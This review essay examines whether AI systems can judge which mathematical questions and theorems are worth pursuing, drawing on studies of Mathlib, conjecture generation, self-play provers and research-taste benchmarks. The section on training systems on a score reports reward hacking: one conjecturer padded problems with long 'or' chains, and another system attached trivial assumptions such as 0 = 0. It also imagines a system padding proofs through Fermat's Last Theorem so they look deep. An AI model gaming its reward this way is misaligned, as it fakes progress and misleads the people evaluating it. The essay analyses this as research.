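The fifteen measures combined beat each measure alone. They also beat the language model, but that comparison is unfair because the model was given only the statements. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the combined measures on main results and named theorems, and scored higher on curated lists, 0.820 to 0.775. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's information about which results people teach and survey. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, and a current one might do better.

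An AUROC of 0.783 is good enough to shorten a long list of theorems but not to pick the best one. In a subfield with 10,000 theorems that nobody marked as main results, about 2,170 of them would, on average, rank above a given main result. Some of those may deserve to be main results, since contributors overlook things.

Adding later use to the fifteen measures barely changed the AUROC for any of the three groups, so a system would not have to wait years to predict which theorems people single out. But later use by itself predicts the three groups' choices poorly, even though it is much closer to fruitfulness than a place on a list is. These choices therefore seem to reflect interestingness more than fruitfulness, and a system that learned to predict them could still be bad at finding fruitful results.

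### Shared standards and different choices

A single score would be of little use if every group of mathematicians valued different things. To check, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three groups together and calculated how much of each group's signal they kept. This *share* is the AUROC's advantage over guessing with the shared weights, divided by its advantage with the group's own weights. For main results it is

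(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 0.91.

The share is 99% for curated lists and 98% for names.

Any two of the groups share only 3 to 10% of the theorems that at least one of them singled out, so these figures do not mean that mathematicians agree on 91% or more of theorems. The groups like the same kind of theorem, one whose proof is long relative to its statement and rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields, but they choose different examples. The formula also does not reflect any disagreement about qualities that the fifteen measures miss, such as elegance.

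The 91% is also somewhat inflated, because the main results helped determine the shared weights. Weights fitted only to the curated lists reached 0.737 on main results, a share of 84% by the same formula, and weights fitted only to names reached 0.706, a share of 73%.

Even so, the agreement is considerable. Separate weights for each subfield, such as algebra or probability, did no better than common ones. Individual mathematicians have their own tastes, but these differences are small compared with what they share. For 500 prolific authors, Gangloff split each author's papers into two halves and measured from each half how the author's preferences departed from the average. The two measurements correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from different authors.

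The shared weights fail on some of the simplest results. Gangloff applied them to Metamath, another library of formal proofs, where many theorems have descriptive names such as "commutative law". The AUROC for these was 0.416, so the weights ranked them below ordinary theorems more often than not. The commutative law is shallow by every measure of proof depth, yet much of mathematics depends on it. A score that rises with depth would therefore undervalue some of the most useful statements a new theory could contain.

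### Predicting later selections

A score may match choices mathematicians have already made by reflecting reputations. Gangloff therefore also tested whether the scores could predict later choices.

The first test took four dates in 2024 and 2025, fitted weights to the curated lists as they stood on each date, and ranked the theorems not yet listed. Half of the theorems that curators later added had ranked above about 87 to 89% of the rest, and the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85. The language model scored higher, at 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions were old mathematics that had only recently been formalised. Roth's theorem on evenly spaced runs of three numbers, which dates from 1953, was among those the model ranked highest. As Gangloff acknowledges, this is mostly a forecast of what curators will do, and less of where research will go.

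Citations are a closer test of fruitfulness. Gangloff collected sentences in later papers that cite a specific numbered theorem or lemma, which gave 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results. The measures reached an AUROC of 0.569 at telling cited results from uncited ones, the language model 0.591, and the two together 0.601. Using only whether a result was a theorem or a lemma, and whether the authors had stated it in their introduction, gave 0.625. The authors' judgment of what mattered therefore predicted later citations slightly better than the scores did, though adding the scores improved the prediction a little.

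This test is harder than the one in Mathlib because it compares a result with others from the same paper. Matching citations to theorems also introduced errors. The true AUROC may be somewhat higher, but there is no evidence here that anyone can yet reliably predict which results other mathematicians will build on.

Memorization does not explain the limited success of these methods. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted after the language models were released and predicted which results their authors had put in the introduction. Both the measures and the language model did better on these papers than on older ones.

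### What is left without a proof

The main limit of Gangloff's study for choosing questions is that several of the most informative measures, including dependency height, come from the proof, and someone has to choose before there is a proof to measure.

In Mathlib, the measures of the statement alone keep a surprising amount of the signal. Applying the share formula to the table gives (0.674 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 61%, for main results, and about 90% for both curated lists and named theorems. Mathlib is an easy case, though, because most of it is established mathematics that people already thought worth formalising. In a sample of 20,144 research papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff used the statements to predict which results appeared in the papers' introductions. The simple measures reached only 0.529, barely better than guessing. The language model reached 0.669 from the same statements,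 so they contain information about interest that is not captured by length and novelty.

Even the bare statement of a theorem benefits from hindsight, because its author usually settles on the hypotheses after discovering which ones the proof needs, and states the version that turned out to be true. With an open question, a mathematician may have to choose among ten versions without knowing that three are false, five are trivial, and one is hopeless.

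Gangloff ran a test that resembles this choice. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and a prover confirmed the variants used in the test. The task was to pick the original from typically six candidates. The score did well at first, mainly because the preceding text in each Lean file leads up to the original theorem. Without that clue, the score picked the original in 33% of groups and the language model that rated theorems did so in 34%, compared with 21% for guessing.

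The 33% probably overstates what the score had learned. When Gangloff left special cases out of the fitting and then tested on them, the score ranked the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time. It had learned how the language model builds variants rather than why mathematicians had kept the original theorem.

Definitions are even harder to score. Contributors to Mathlib have marked 2,735 definitions as main ones, and the measures available in advance predicted their choices with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.549 for the language model. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.677, but a definition's form did not help predict how much people would later use it. Since a research programme often begins with a new concept, these results are the study's strongest support for the claim that slow feedback makes questions hard to choose. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep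 a new definition provisionally, prove things with it, and judge it by the results. That would be a small version of exploring a question before committing to it, with the same difficulty of deciding which results should count.

### How people and models rate open problems

People judge the worth of open problems before they are solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems, uses 68 open Erdős problems, each chosen because a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. So experts can at least sort existing problems into more and less important ones, and a model might learn to imitate them.

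*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate problems. The researchers recruited 63 people with some experience of college mathematics through an online platform. Each person rated ten problems for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100, after thinking for at least a minute. Two of the 18 problems were controls, and the rest came from American school competitions or were variants that the researchers wrote. The researchers also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Twelve language models from five families did the same tasks.

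The models' average ratings matched people's quite well. The squared correlation, *R*², is the fraction of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for. The *R*² between each model's average ratings and the online participants' averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, the *R*² between the halves was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves.

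That result is less impressive than it sounds because there were only 18 problems, and one of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?", which almost any judge would rate as dull. A few easy cases like this can greatly raise a correlation.

The models also seem to have reached their ratings differently from people. An average person's ratings of interest and difficulty had an *R*² of 0.47, so people often found hard problems boring or easy ones charming. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the *R*² was at least 0.9, almost as if they took "interesting" to mean "difficult". Rating research this way would penalise results like Bessis's second-best theorem, which good preliminaries had made easy to prove.

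People's ratings also varied more than most models' ratings did. Mishra and colleagues measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread of answers into another's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human participants, and 12.4 to 21.9 points between people and individual models. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the closest, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were among the furthest away. A strong model that gives nearly the same rating every time will score badly on this test even if its rating is sensible. But Mistral's models also matched people's average ratings best, which counts against the idea that skill at solving problems automatically comes with human taste in choosing them.

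None of the raters were chosen for their research experience. A school competition problem is interesting if it is fun to solve, but a research question may be dull to work on and still open up a field. The study therefore shows that language models can approximate an ordinary person's sense of what makes a good puzzle, which is quite different from judging whether a research question will be fruitful.

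The results on AI-written problems are more worrying for developers, because any system that learns to pose questions will be judged on questions it wrote. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated the rest. The participants found many of them interesting, with average ratings around 60. But the best of the twelve models at predicting these ratings reached a correlation of only 0.336 (*R*² of about 0.11). Models that predicted people's ratings well on human-written problems were no better than others on AI-written ones.

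*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) tested newer judges on material much closer to research. For each of 30 mathematics papers, two AI agents each proposed a follow-up conjecture. One agent first recorded how the theorems in related papers build on one another, and the other had no prescribed method. Three language models then each chose between the two conjectures based on their potential contribution to the field. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced them.

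The mathematician agreed with the models' majority on 9 of the 12 papers. Given how often each side favoured each agent, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.47, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Coin flips would match the mathematician on at least 9 of the 12 papers about 7% of the time.

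The study also found a trade-off between worth and credibility. Excluding ties, the model judges rated the first agent's conjecture more significant 66% of the time, but the other agent's more plausible 68% of the time. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that rewarding provability alone may produce routine consequences of known theorems, while rewarding ambition alone may produce false claims. Somebody would have to choose the balance, which probably varies, since a false but suggestive conjecture can sometimes lead to good mathematics. Nobody has proved any of the study's conjectures, so the results show which ones a mathematician prefers but not yet which ones will be fruitful.

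### Training a system on a score

A score that ranks existing theorems fairly well can still fail when a system trains on it. Suppose a judge's score is the true worth of a question plus a random error, and the two vary equally widely. If both follow a bell curve, a question that scores 10 points above average will, on average, be only 5 points better than average, with the other 5 points due to error. Training makes this worse because the system learns what causes the errors that raise its score and produces more of it.

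This has happened in systems that train on problems they generate. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Conjecturer, to invent practice problems for another, the Solver, which was meant to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed statements in Lean. The Solver made eight attempts at each invented problem. If a fraction *s* of the attempts succeeded, the Conjecturer's reward was 1 − *s*, or zero if the problem was impossible or among the easiest 30%. One success in eight earned 0.875 and four earned 0.5, so the reward was highest for problems the Solver could barely solve.

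The system found an easy way to make such problems. As training went on, nearly all its conclusions became chains of claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% in the original set, and they grew to almost ten times the usual length. These chains resemble the "and" statements that Barkeshli and colleagues use as their silliest example, except that here the system discovered the trick itself. It produced far more solvable problems than before, but they did little to help the Solver prove its assigned statements.

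Bailey and colleagues dealt with this by adding a third model, the Guide, which scored each invented problem from 0 to 1 for relevance to an unsolved target and for clean formulation. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. A messy problem scoring 0.875 for difficulty and 0.1 for quality would receive about 0.09, while a clean one scoring 0.5 for difficulty and 0.9 for quality would receive 0.45. With the Guide in place, the invented problems kept roughly the length and form of the originals.

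So a language model's judgements of what is natural can keep training from going wrong, at least for a while. But the gain in theorems proved was small. The team estimated from the training curves that the Solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below about 1.1 points with caution. The Guide's standards also came from people, since the researchers had read invented problems from a long trial run, identified what was wrong with them, and told the Guide to give such problems lower scores. The Guide also judged each problem by its usefulness for an existing target, so it never had to recognise a promising new direction.

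The usual signs of progress sometimes improve as the conjectures get worse. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a system that invents statements and learns to prove them. The share of arithmetic conjectures that one version could prove rose sharply because it had begun to attach needless assumptions to trivial conclusions. The most common of these was often 0 = 0.

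Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also start from the tendency of such systems to generate "artificially complex and nonfundamental theorems". They propose rewarding a conjecturer for the diversity of its theorems, calculated from how similar neighbouring theorems are. This should stop a system from repeating the same padded statement. But diversity has the same weakness as novelty as a measure, because a collection of theorems can be very diverse and contain nothing worth knowing.

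Gangloff's score has not faced this kind of pressure, since nobody wrote the theorems in Mathlib to do well on it, but it would be easy to exploit. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem can be used to prove that the cube root of 2 is not a fraction. If it were equal to *a*/*b*, then *a*³ would equal 2*b*³, which is *b*³ + *b*³, and the theorem rules out any solution in positive whole numbers. This proof is correct but needlessly elaborate, since an ordinary one takes a few lines of school arithmetic. In Lean, however, the result would now rest on the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with its enormous dependency height and its ideas from many fields. A system trained on the score could learn to take such detours everywhere, and its theorems would look deep to any program that measured depth by the proof it was given.

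The obvious fix is to measure the shortest proof instead. Barkeshli and colleagues do something similar when they require a discovery system to recognise whether a theorem is easy to prove from its existing knowledge. But nobody has a practical way to find shortest proofs in general, so the measurement would have to use the shortest proof some prover had found so far. A system could still score well by finding statements with simple proofs that the prover had missed.

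Developers could also keep correcting the judge by having experts rate the system's latest questions and training the judge on their ratings. This would address the weakness that Mishra and colleagues found on AI-written problems, but it would take a lot of expert time. If experts spent half an hour on each comparison, matching the 720,341 citation pairs that Tong and colleagues used would take about 360,000 hours, or 180 people working full time for a year. A judge that had already learned from citations might need far fewer comparisons, and a large AI company could afford even the full number. But the experts would have to start again each time the system learned to write a kind of question they had not seen.

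## What AI systems have conjectured and defined on their own

Programs were proposing mathematical concepts and conjectures long before they could prove anything difficult. Douglas Lenat wrote the 1976 program AM as a doctoral student at Stanford. It started from basic ideas about sets and used 243 hand-written rules to build new concepts and choose which to explore. AM kept a ranked list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. It repeatedly carried out the top task and added any new tasks this suggested. It got from sets to arithmetic, and then rediscovered divisors, primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

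Mathematicians already knew the notable things AM found. Lenat at first thought it had found a new idea in numbers such as 12, which have more divisors than any smaller number, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long paper about them in 1915. AM also ran out of good ideas. Lenat thought this was because its rules, written for sets, gave poor guidance about number theory, and AM could not write better ones.

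In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote a narrower program called Graffiti, which worked on graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Fajtlowicz gave it a collection of graphs and a list of quantities to calculate for each one. Graffiti searched for inequalities between these quantities that held for every graph in the collection, and output them as conjectures about all graphs.

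Far too many inequalities pass that test, so Fajtlowicz later added a filter called the Dalmatian heuristic. It keeps a new conjecture only if, for at least one graph in the collection, the conjecture gives a better bound than all those already kept. Suppose a quantity equals 2, 3 and 5 on three graphs, and the best lower bounds from the existing conjectures are 2, 2 and 4. The program keeps a new conjecture that gives bounds of 1, 3 and 3 because it improves the bound on the second graph. It drops one that gives 2, 2 and 3 because it improves none of the bounds.

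One of Graffiti's early conjectures was that the average distance of a graph is never greater than its independence number. The average distance is the average number of steps between two points, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. These quantities seem to have little to do with each other. For four points joined in a row, they are about 1.67 and 2. Fan Chung, a leading graph theorist, proved the conjecture in 1988. Others, including Erdős, who had posed many questions himself, worked on further conjectures from the program.

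Simon Colton developed the program HR with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh in the late 1990s. Unlike Graffiti, HR could define new quantities, building each definition from older ones with a small set of rules. For example, it defined the numbers whose count of divisors is itself a divisor. The number 9 qualifies because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and 3 divides 9, while 10 does not because it has four divisors and 4 does not divide 10.

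Colton called these numbers refactorable and wrote a paper about them, but the mathematicians Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined them in 1990. Colton conjectured that there are always at least half as many refactorable numbers up to *n* as there are primes, and in 2002 Joshua Zelinsky proved this for all sufficiently large *n*. The program's concept led to a little more mathematics, but a person picked it out of the program's output and asked the question that Zelinsky answered.

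### Patterns in tables of numbers

Two projects published in *Nature* in 2021 used computers to find patterns that people then turned into theorems. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, by Davies, Veličković and colleagues, describes one of them, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and mathematicians who study knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same when the loop is moved without being cut. Some come from algebra, such as a whole number called the *signature*, and others measure the geometry of the space around the knot, such as the volume of that space.

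1. The mathematicians suspected that the geometric invariants were connected with the signature, though nobody knew how.
2. The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It did far better than guessing, which suggested that there was a connection to find.
3. They calculated which inputs affected the prediction most. Three stood out, all describing the geometry very close to the knot.
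4. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature, with an error that the volume limits.
5. They found counterexamples to this version and proved a corrected one.

The corrected theorem says that for some constant *c*, every knot *K* of the relevant type satisfies

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³,

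where *σ* is the signature, vol is the volume and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the surrounding space becomes. The network contributed a valuable hint, but it did not state a conjecture. People chose the question, defined the slope and repaired the conjecture when it failed.

The Ramanujan Machine did state conjectures. It searched for formulas that express constants such as π and *e* as continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions without end. One of its finds was

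*e*/(*e* − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Stopping at 4/8 already gives 3.784, which matches the left-hand side to three decimal places. The program calculated both sides of many candidate formulas and kept the formulas whose two sides agreed to many digits. The mathematicians Robert Dougherty-Bliss and Doron Zeilberger then proved some of the conjectures and extended them to infinite families of formulas.

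### Learning which concepts to explore

AM and HR relied on rules written by people to judge what was interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, a 2025 paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, describes a program that searches for such rules. The system works in an environment called FERMAT, which starts with a few concepts and has nine rules for building definitions and four for forming conjectures. In number theory, the system passes the conjectures to Z3, an existing logic solver, to prove or refute.

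Applying a few simple rules in turn is enough to define the primes. From "*y* equals *x* times *z*", one rule produces "some *z* exists for which *y* equals *x* times *z*", which means that *x* divides *y*. Another rule counts how many *x* divide a given *y*, and requiring exactly two divisors gives the primes. The same rules also produce a huge number of useless concepts, so the system needs a measure of interestingness to decide what to develop. It finds one by repeating four steps.

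1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones. Each measure is a short program that rates a concept by features such as how many examples it has and how the system built it.
2. Each new measure guides several explorations, in which FERMAT favours the concepts that the measure rates highly.
3. An exploration earns one point for every item it finds from a list of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems in an introductory number theory textbook.
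4. The average number of points becomes the measure's score, and the measures with high scores go back to the language model. In every eighth round, the language model also picks out useful pieces of code for later measures to reuse.

Starting from basic arithmetic, one-minute explorations using the best measures found this way reached an average of 23.98 of the 180 items. Random choice reached 4.44, and the best of HR's old measures, which gives higher scores to concepts that take fewer steps to build, reached 8.55. Tsoukalas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a stronger model, for measures without giving it any feedback, and those averaged only 6.46. They tended to overrate the concepts the exploration started with, which led the exploration away from the material in the textbook.

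This is good evidence that a system can learn what to explore from results, as people who expect AI to acquire taste would predict. Reusing code contributed little. The average without it was 22.41, and the scores with it varied too much across the four runs for the difference to be meaningful. But the experiment relied on a textbook as its answer key, so a concept missing from the textbook earned no points, however good it was. The system therefore learned to find concepts that people had already singled out.

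Rediscovery is a reasonable way to test a method. Barkeshli and colleagues accept it in their criteria for autonomous discovery, which require a system to go beyond what it started with but not to find anything new to people. Their last criterion is harder to meet, because it requires a system to keep making new discoveries without limit as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge and runs again. FERMAT can learn better rules, unlike AM, but it still gets stuck early. By the time it has found the primes, it has accumulated so many other concepts that it can do little that is worthwhile with them. Its best measures also score equality too highly, which fills its theories with empty statements.

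Like Bailey and colleagues' later system, Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's *STP* (2025) trains a conjecturer and a prover together, with no list of interesting items to find. In *STP*, a single language model plays both roles. As conjecturer, it reads an existing theorem and writes a related statement, ideally one that the prover can only just prove.

Dong and Ma's method proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of competition-style problems, an impressive gain over the 13.2% proved by the best earlier method. But the conjectures were practice material for the prover, and Dong and Ma judged them by how much they helped it. In this they resemble a teacher's exercises, which few people would call a research programme.

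### Looking for the next Riemann hypothesis

A much more ambitious system from July 2026 is meant to find conjectures that could reorganise a whole area of mathematics. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues report that simply asking a language model for a new conjecture does not reliably work. The model tends to rephrase famous conjectures, extend existing theories in obvious ways, or produce a grand narrative with no checkable claim.

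They think major conjectures tend to appear in areas that show signs of readiness. For instance, calculations show a stable pattern that nobody can explain, mathematicians have proved a series of weaker results that seem to be approaching a stronger one, or people know the main term in a formula but not the size of the error. The Riemann hypothesis fits the last description well, because it is equivalent to a tight limit on the error in a formula for counting primes.

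The system takes as input a description of one area, along with the existing evidence and partial results there. People can also supply candidate conjectures. The system then works in three stages.

1. It drafts candidates, recording for each one the objects involved, the proposed relation between them and the evidence for it.
2. It scores each draft for foundationality (whether it concerns basic structure), novelty and potential significance. It also records its reasons and any warning signs, such as an object that remains too vague.
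3. It writes the survivors as statements in Lean and runs three checks. Lean must accept the statement as well formed, a search command called *exact?* must fail to prove it directly from Mathlib, and *aesop*, a tool that automates routine proofs, must fail too.

All twenty candidates in the experiment passed all three checks, and the system found no duplicates or near-duplicates among them. This shows that the system can turn conjectures into formal statements, which is useful, but it is hardly any evidence that the conjectures are good. A false statement always passes the last two checks, because no sound tool can prove it. A claim that some very distant digit of pi is 7 would pass them too. Wong and colleagues describe these two checks as probes, not final mathematical judgements. Since every candidate passed, the checks did not separate better conjectures from worse ones.

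Recognising a major conjecture is therefore left entirely to the second stage. Its questions are sensible ones that a mathematician might well ask, but they are hard to answer in advance, as the slow reception of Thurston's geometrization conjecture suggests. The test of this system will be whether any mathematician spends a few months on one of the twenty.

### How far up the ladder these systems got

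The table places each system on the ladder from solving to originating. Adoption matters only from step 4 upwards, so a system can reach step 3 even if nobody tried to interest mathematicians in it.

| System | What it chose | What or who filtered the output | Response from mathematicians | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts to develop from set theory | Hand-written rules, then Lenat | They already knew its notable finds | 3 |
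| Graffiti | Inequalities between given quantities | Tests on sample graphs, then Fajtlowicz | Chung, Erdős and others worked on them | 4 |
| HR | New definitions | Hand-written measures, then Colton | Zelinsky answered a question of Colton's | 3 |
| Knot network (2021) | Which measurements mattered | Mathematicians | They defined a new quantity and proved a theorem | 2 |
| Ramanujan Machine | Formulas of a given type | Numerical agreement | Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger proved and extended some | 4 |
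| FERMAT | Concepts and conjectures to develop | A learned measure, scored against a textbook | Not measured | 3 |
| STP | Practice statements near known theorems | A prover's success rate | Not measured | 3 |
| Wong and colleagues' framework | Candidate conjectures in a given area | Model scores and Lean checks | Not measured | 3, until someone adopts one |

Several of these placings are debatable. Fajtlowicz decided which of Graffiti's conjectures to circulate, so some of the credit for choosing them is his. A strict reader might also call the Ramanujan Machine's formulas variants, since mathematicians had been collecting continued fractions for centuries. But both programs produced specific questions that nobody had asked and that experts thought worth their time.

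These two programs reached the highest step in the table, although neither used a language model or had anything resembling taste. They succeeded because people had chosen the form of the questions very well. Graph theorists care about average distance and independence number, so a surprising inequality between the two is likely to interest them. Almost any simple formula for π or *e* is attractive. Once the form is chosen, a program needs only to find statements that hold up under many calculations and are not obvious from earlier ones, and a computer can check both.

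That makes step 4 weaker evidence of taste than it may seem. A system can get an expert to work on one question by filling in a template that experts already like. To start a research programme, it would have to find the template itself, a kind of question that turns out to be worth asking many times. Today's language models are far more flexible than Graffiti and could in principle propose new kinds of questions. But *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, November 2026) says that models do not yet explore mathematics without a fixed objective.

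### What mathematicians have built on

Mathematicians have responded much faster to AI's recent answers than they did to Graffiti's questions. Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved on the unit distance disproof within weeks. In October, less than a week after OpenAI released its 722 papers, *What even is mathematical output?* (Roberts, 2026) described people improving the new results. The bound on the complexity of a multiplication algorithm had been "dropping rapidly", perhaps mostly in posts on X.

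Others have taken up these results, but people had posed the unit distance question and were already trying to speed up multiplication. After a new bound, the obvious next step is also to improve it. The next step after a new question or definition is much less clear, and mathematicians have to decide whether to spend time on it before they know what it will lead to.

The conjecture behind Chung's theorem is probably still the strongest example of a fruitful question posed by a machine. It was new, the program had stated it exactly, and a leading mathematician proved it in a paper of her own. Refactorable numbers are a weaker example of a machine's definition, because people had defined them first. The natural slope is a better concept than either program produced, but people defined it, with a network's help. None of these is close to a research programme originated by AI.

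### The report that OpenAI would claim research taste

In October 2026, OpenAI was reportedly about to claim something that sounds much closer. On 23 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account with the same name as Roberts's blog, quoted an essay from the middle of that month. According to the essay, leading AI companies were trying to establish that their newest systems show "preliminary signs" of research taste in mathematics. The essay said OpenAI would let an internal model called Bel run on a single problem from one mathematician's area, and then say that the model had found and exhausted all the related problems in that person's research programme.

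The report is unconfirmed. The model's name had been circulating since August, when IT之家's *曝OpenAI已预训练Bel模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news story, reported a leak from an account on X. The leak described Bel as a model with more than ten trillion parameters that had finished the first phase of its training. Anyone could have learned the name from the leak, so it is little evidence that the essay's writer had inside information.

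OpenAI's own announcements that month presented its work differently. Its 6 October statement accompanying the 722 papers describes how it obtained the results, but does not mention research taste or suggest that the model chose its own problems. On 26 October, three days after the Mastodon post, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, also posed by people, about how long certain problems take to solve. It called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said that outside experts would organise groups to understand them.

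If OpenAI demonstrates what the essay describes, the result will be impressive but will belong on step 3 of the ladder. In 1936, Erdős and Turán asked a question about evenly spaced runs of numbers. A system that started from runs of three could go on to runs of four and five, then replace the whole numbers with the primes, or runs on a line with patterns in a grid. Some of these problems are extremely hard, and solving them all would be a major achievement, but they are still variants of a question that Erdős and Turán chose. A very difficult variant can nevertheless be worth more than an original question that leads to no further results.

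Finding the related problems would take some judgement. Any problem has many related ones, most of them dull, so a system that listed only the good ones would have learned something about what mathematicians value. If its list also matched plans that the mathematician had never written down, that would be evidence against the idea that machines can't learn such things. But the system might simply have read the mathematician's papers, which often end with a list of open problems.

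It is doubtful that a good research programme can be "exhausted", because the work lets people ask questions that nobody could have listed at the start. For example, Szemerédi's lemma about large networks, which came out of the Erdős–Turán question, was not on anyone's list of related problems in 1936. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries about AI efforts that "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its full potential. A system that worked through every problem on a list might invent such a lemma, as Szemerédi did, and still stop at the end of the list.

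People have wrongly thought a field was finished before, and Thurston believed topologists did so with foliations. An AI system would reach step 4 if it solved every related problem it could find and then pointed to a question outside the programme that other mathematicians took up. To reach step 5, it would have to do this repeatedly, with its own ideas connecting one question to the next.

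## How AI compares with researchers at choosing what to study

Nobody has yet asked mathematicians and AI systems for questions in the same field and compared what they proposed. First Proof tests only proofs, and the mathematician in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study compared conjectures from two AI agents. The closest comparisons come from machine learning, political science and AI safety research. These studies use "taste" for several different skills, so it matters whether each study involved choosing a question or only deciding how to work on one.

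### Experiments on a fixed problem

AI's best result comes from a test in which people had already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only the last two. Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model, and each has a score to improve. The model being tested describes an experiment but writes no code. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports back, and the tested model decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end chip or five days have passed.

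Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits as the models and designed their experiments without AI help. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. If that expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

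The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The pace of progress also depends on how it is measured. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has been doubling about every three months, but the quality of their final results has been doubling only every 14.6 months.

Even so, this is good evidence that AI can now compete with experts at designing experiments when somebody has fixed the goal. The tasks meet most of Wei's conditions for easy verification, since scoring has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn also made a harder version of four tasks by not telling the models how the work would be scored, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The verifiability explanation predicts a drop like this, but with only four tasks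 it could be due to chance, and no expert attempted the harder version.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a main component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The tasks gave people and models little reason to invent, so the result doesn't show that the models lack taste.

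The strongest experts showed better judgement than Claude Fable 5.1 about which improvements to trust. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A system that surveyed many mathematical questions would need to make the same check to avoid choosing ones that looked promising only by chance.

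Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments. Wen and colleagues recommend handing well-specified problems like this one to AI so that people have time for vaguer and riskier work, which they think needs human judgement most. They did not test this opinion about who should choose questions.

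### Judging the question and the design separately

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) used the same proposals to measure how well AI models choose research questions and how well they devise ways to answer them. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question about cause and effect with a credible way of answering it. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser, as examples of good work.

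AI systems and doctoral candidates in American politics compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly, a judgement about carrying out a study. They also decided which proposal would teach us more about something important if nobody knew either answer yet, a judgement about choosing what to study.

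On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, but almost all leading models from 2026 won more often than they lost. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Newer models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines whom a policy affects.

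Most models still lost to Snyder's papers on the value of the question. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report about the test, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design, but that no OpenAI model won more than 50% on questions. Astra did worse on questions than some cheaper models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 chose significantly better questions than Snyder's papers. With 19 models in the test, one such result could be luck, and the newer Fable 5.2 did not repeat it.

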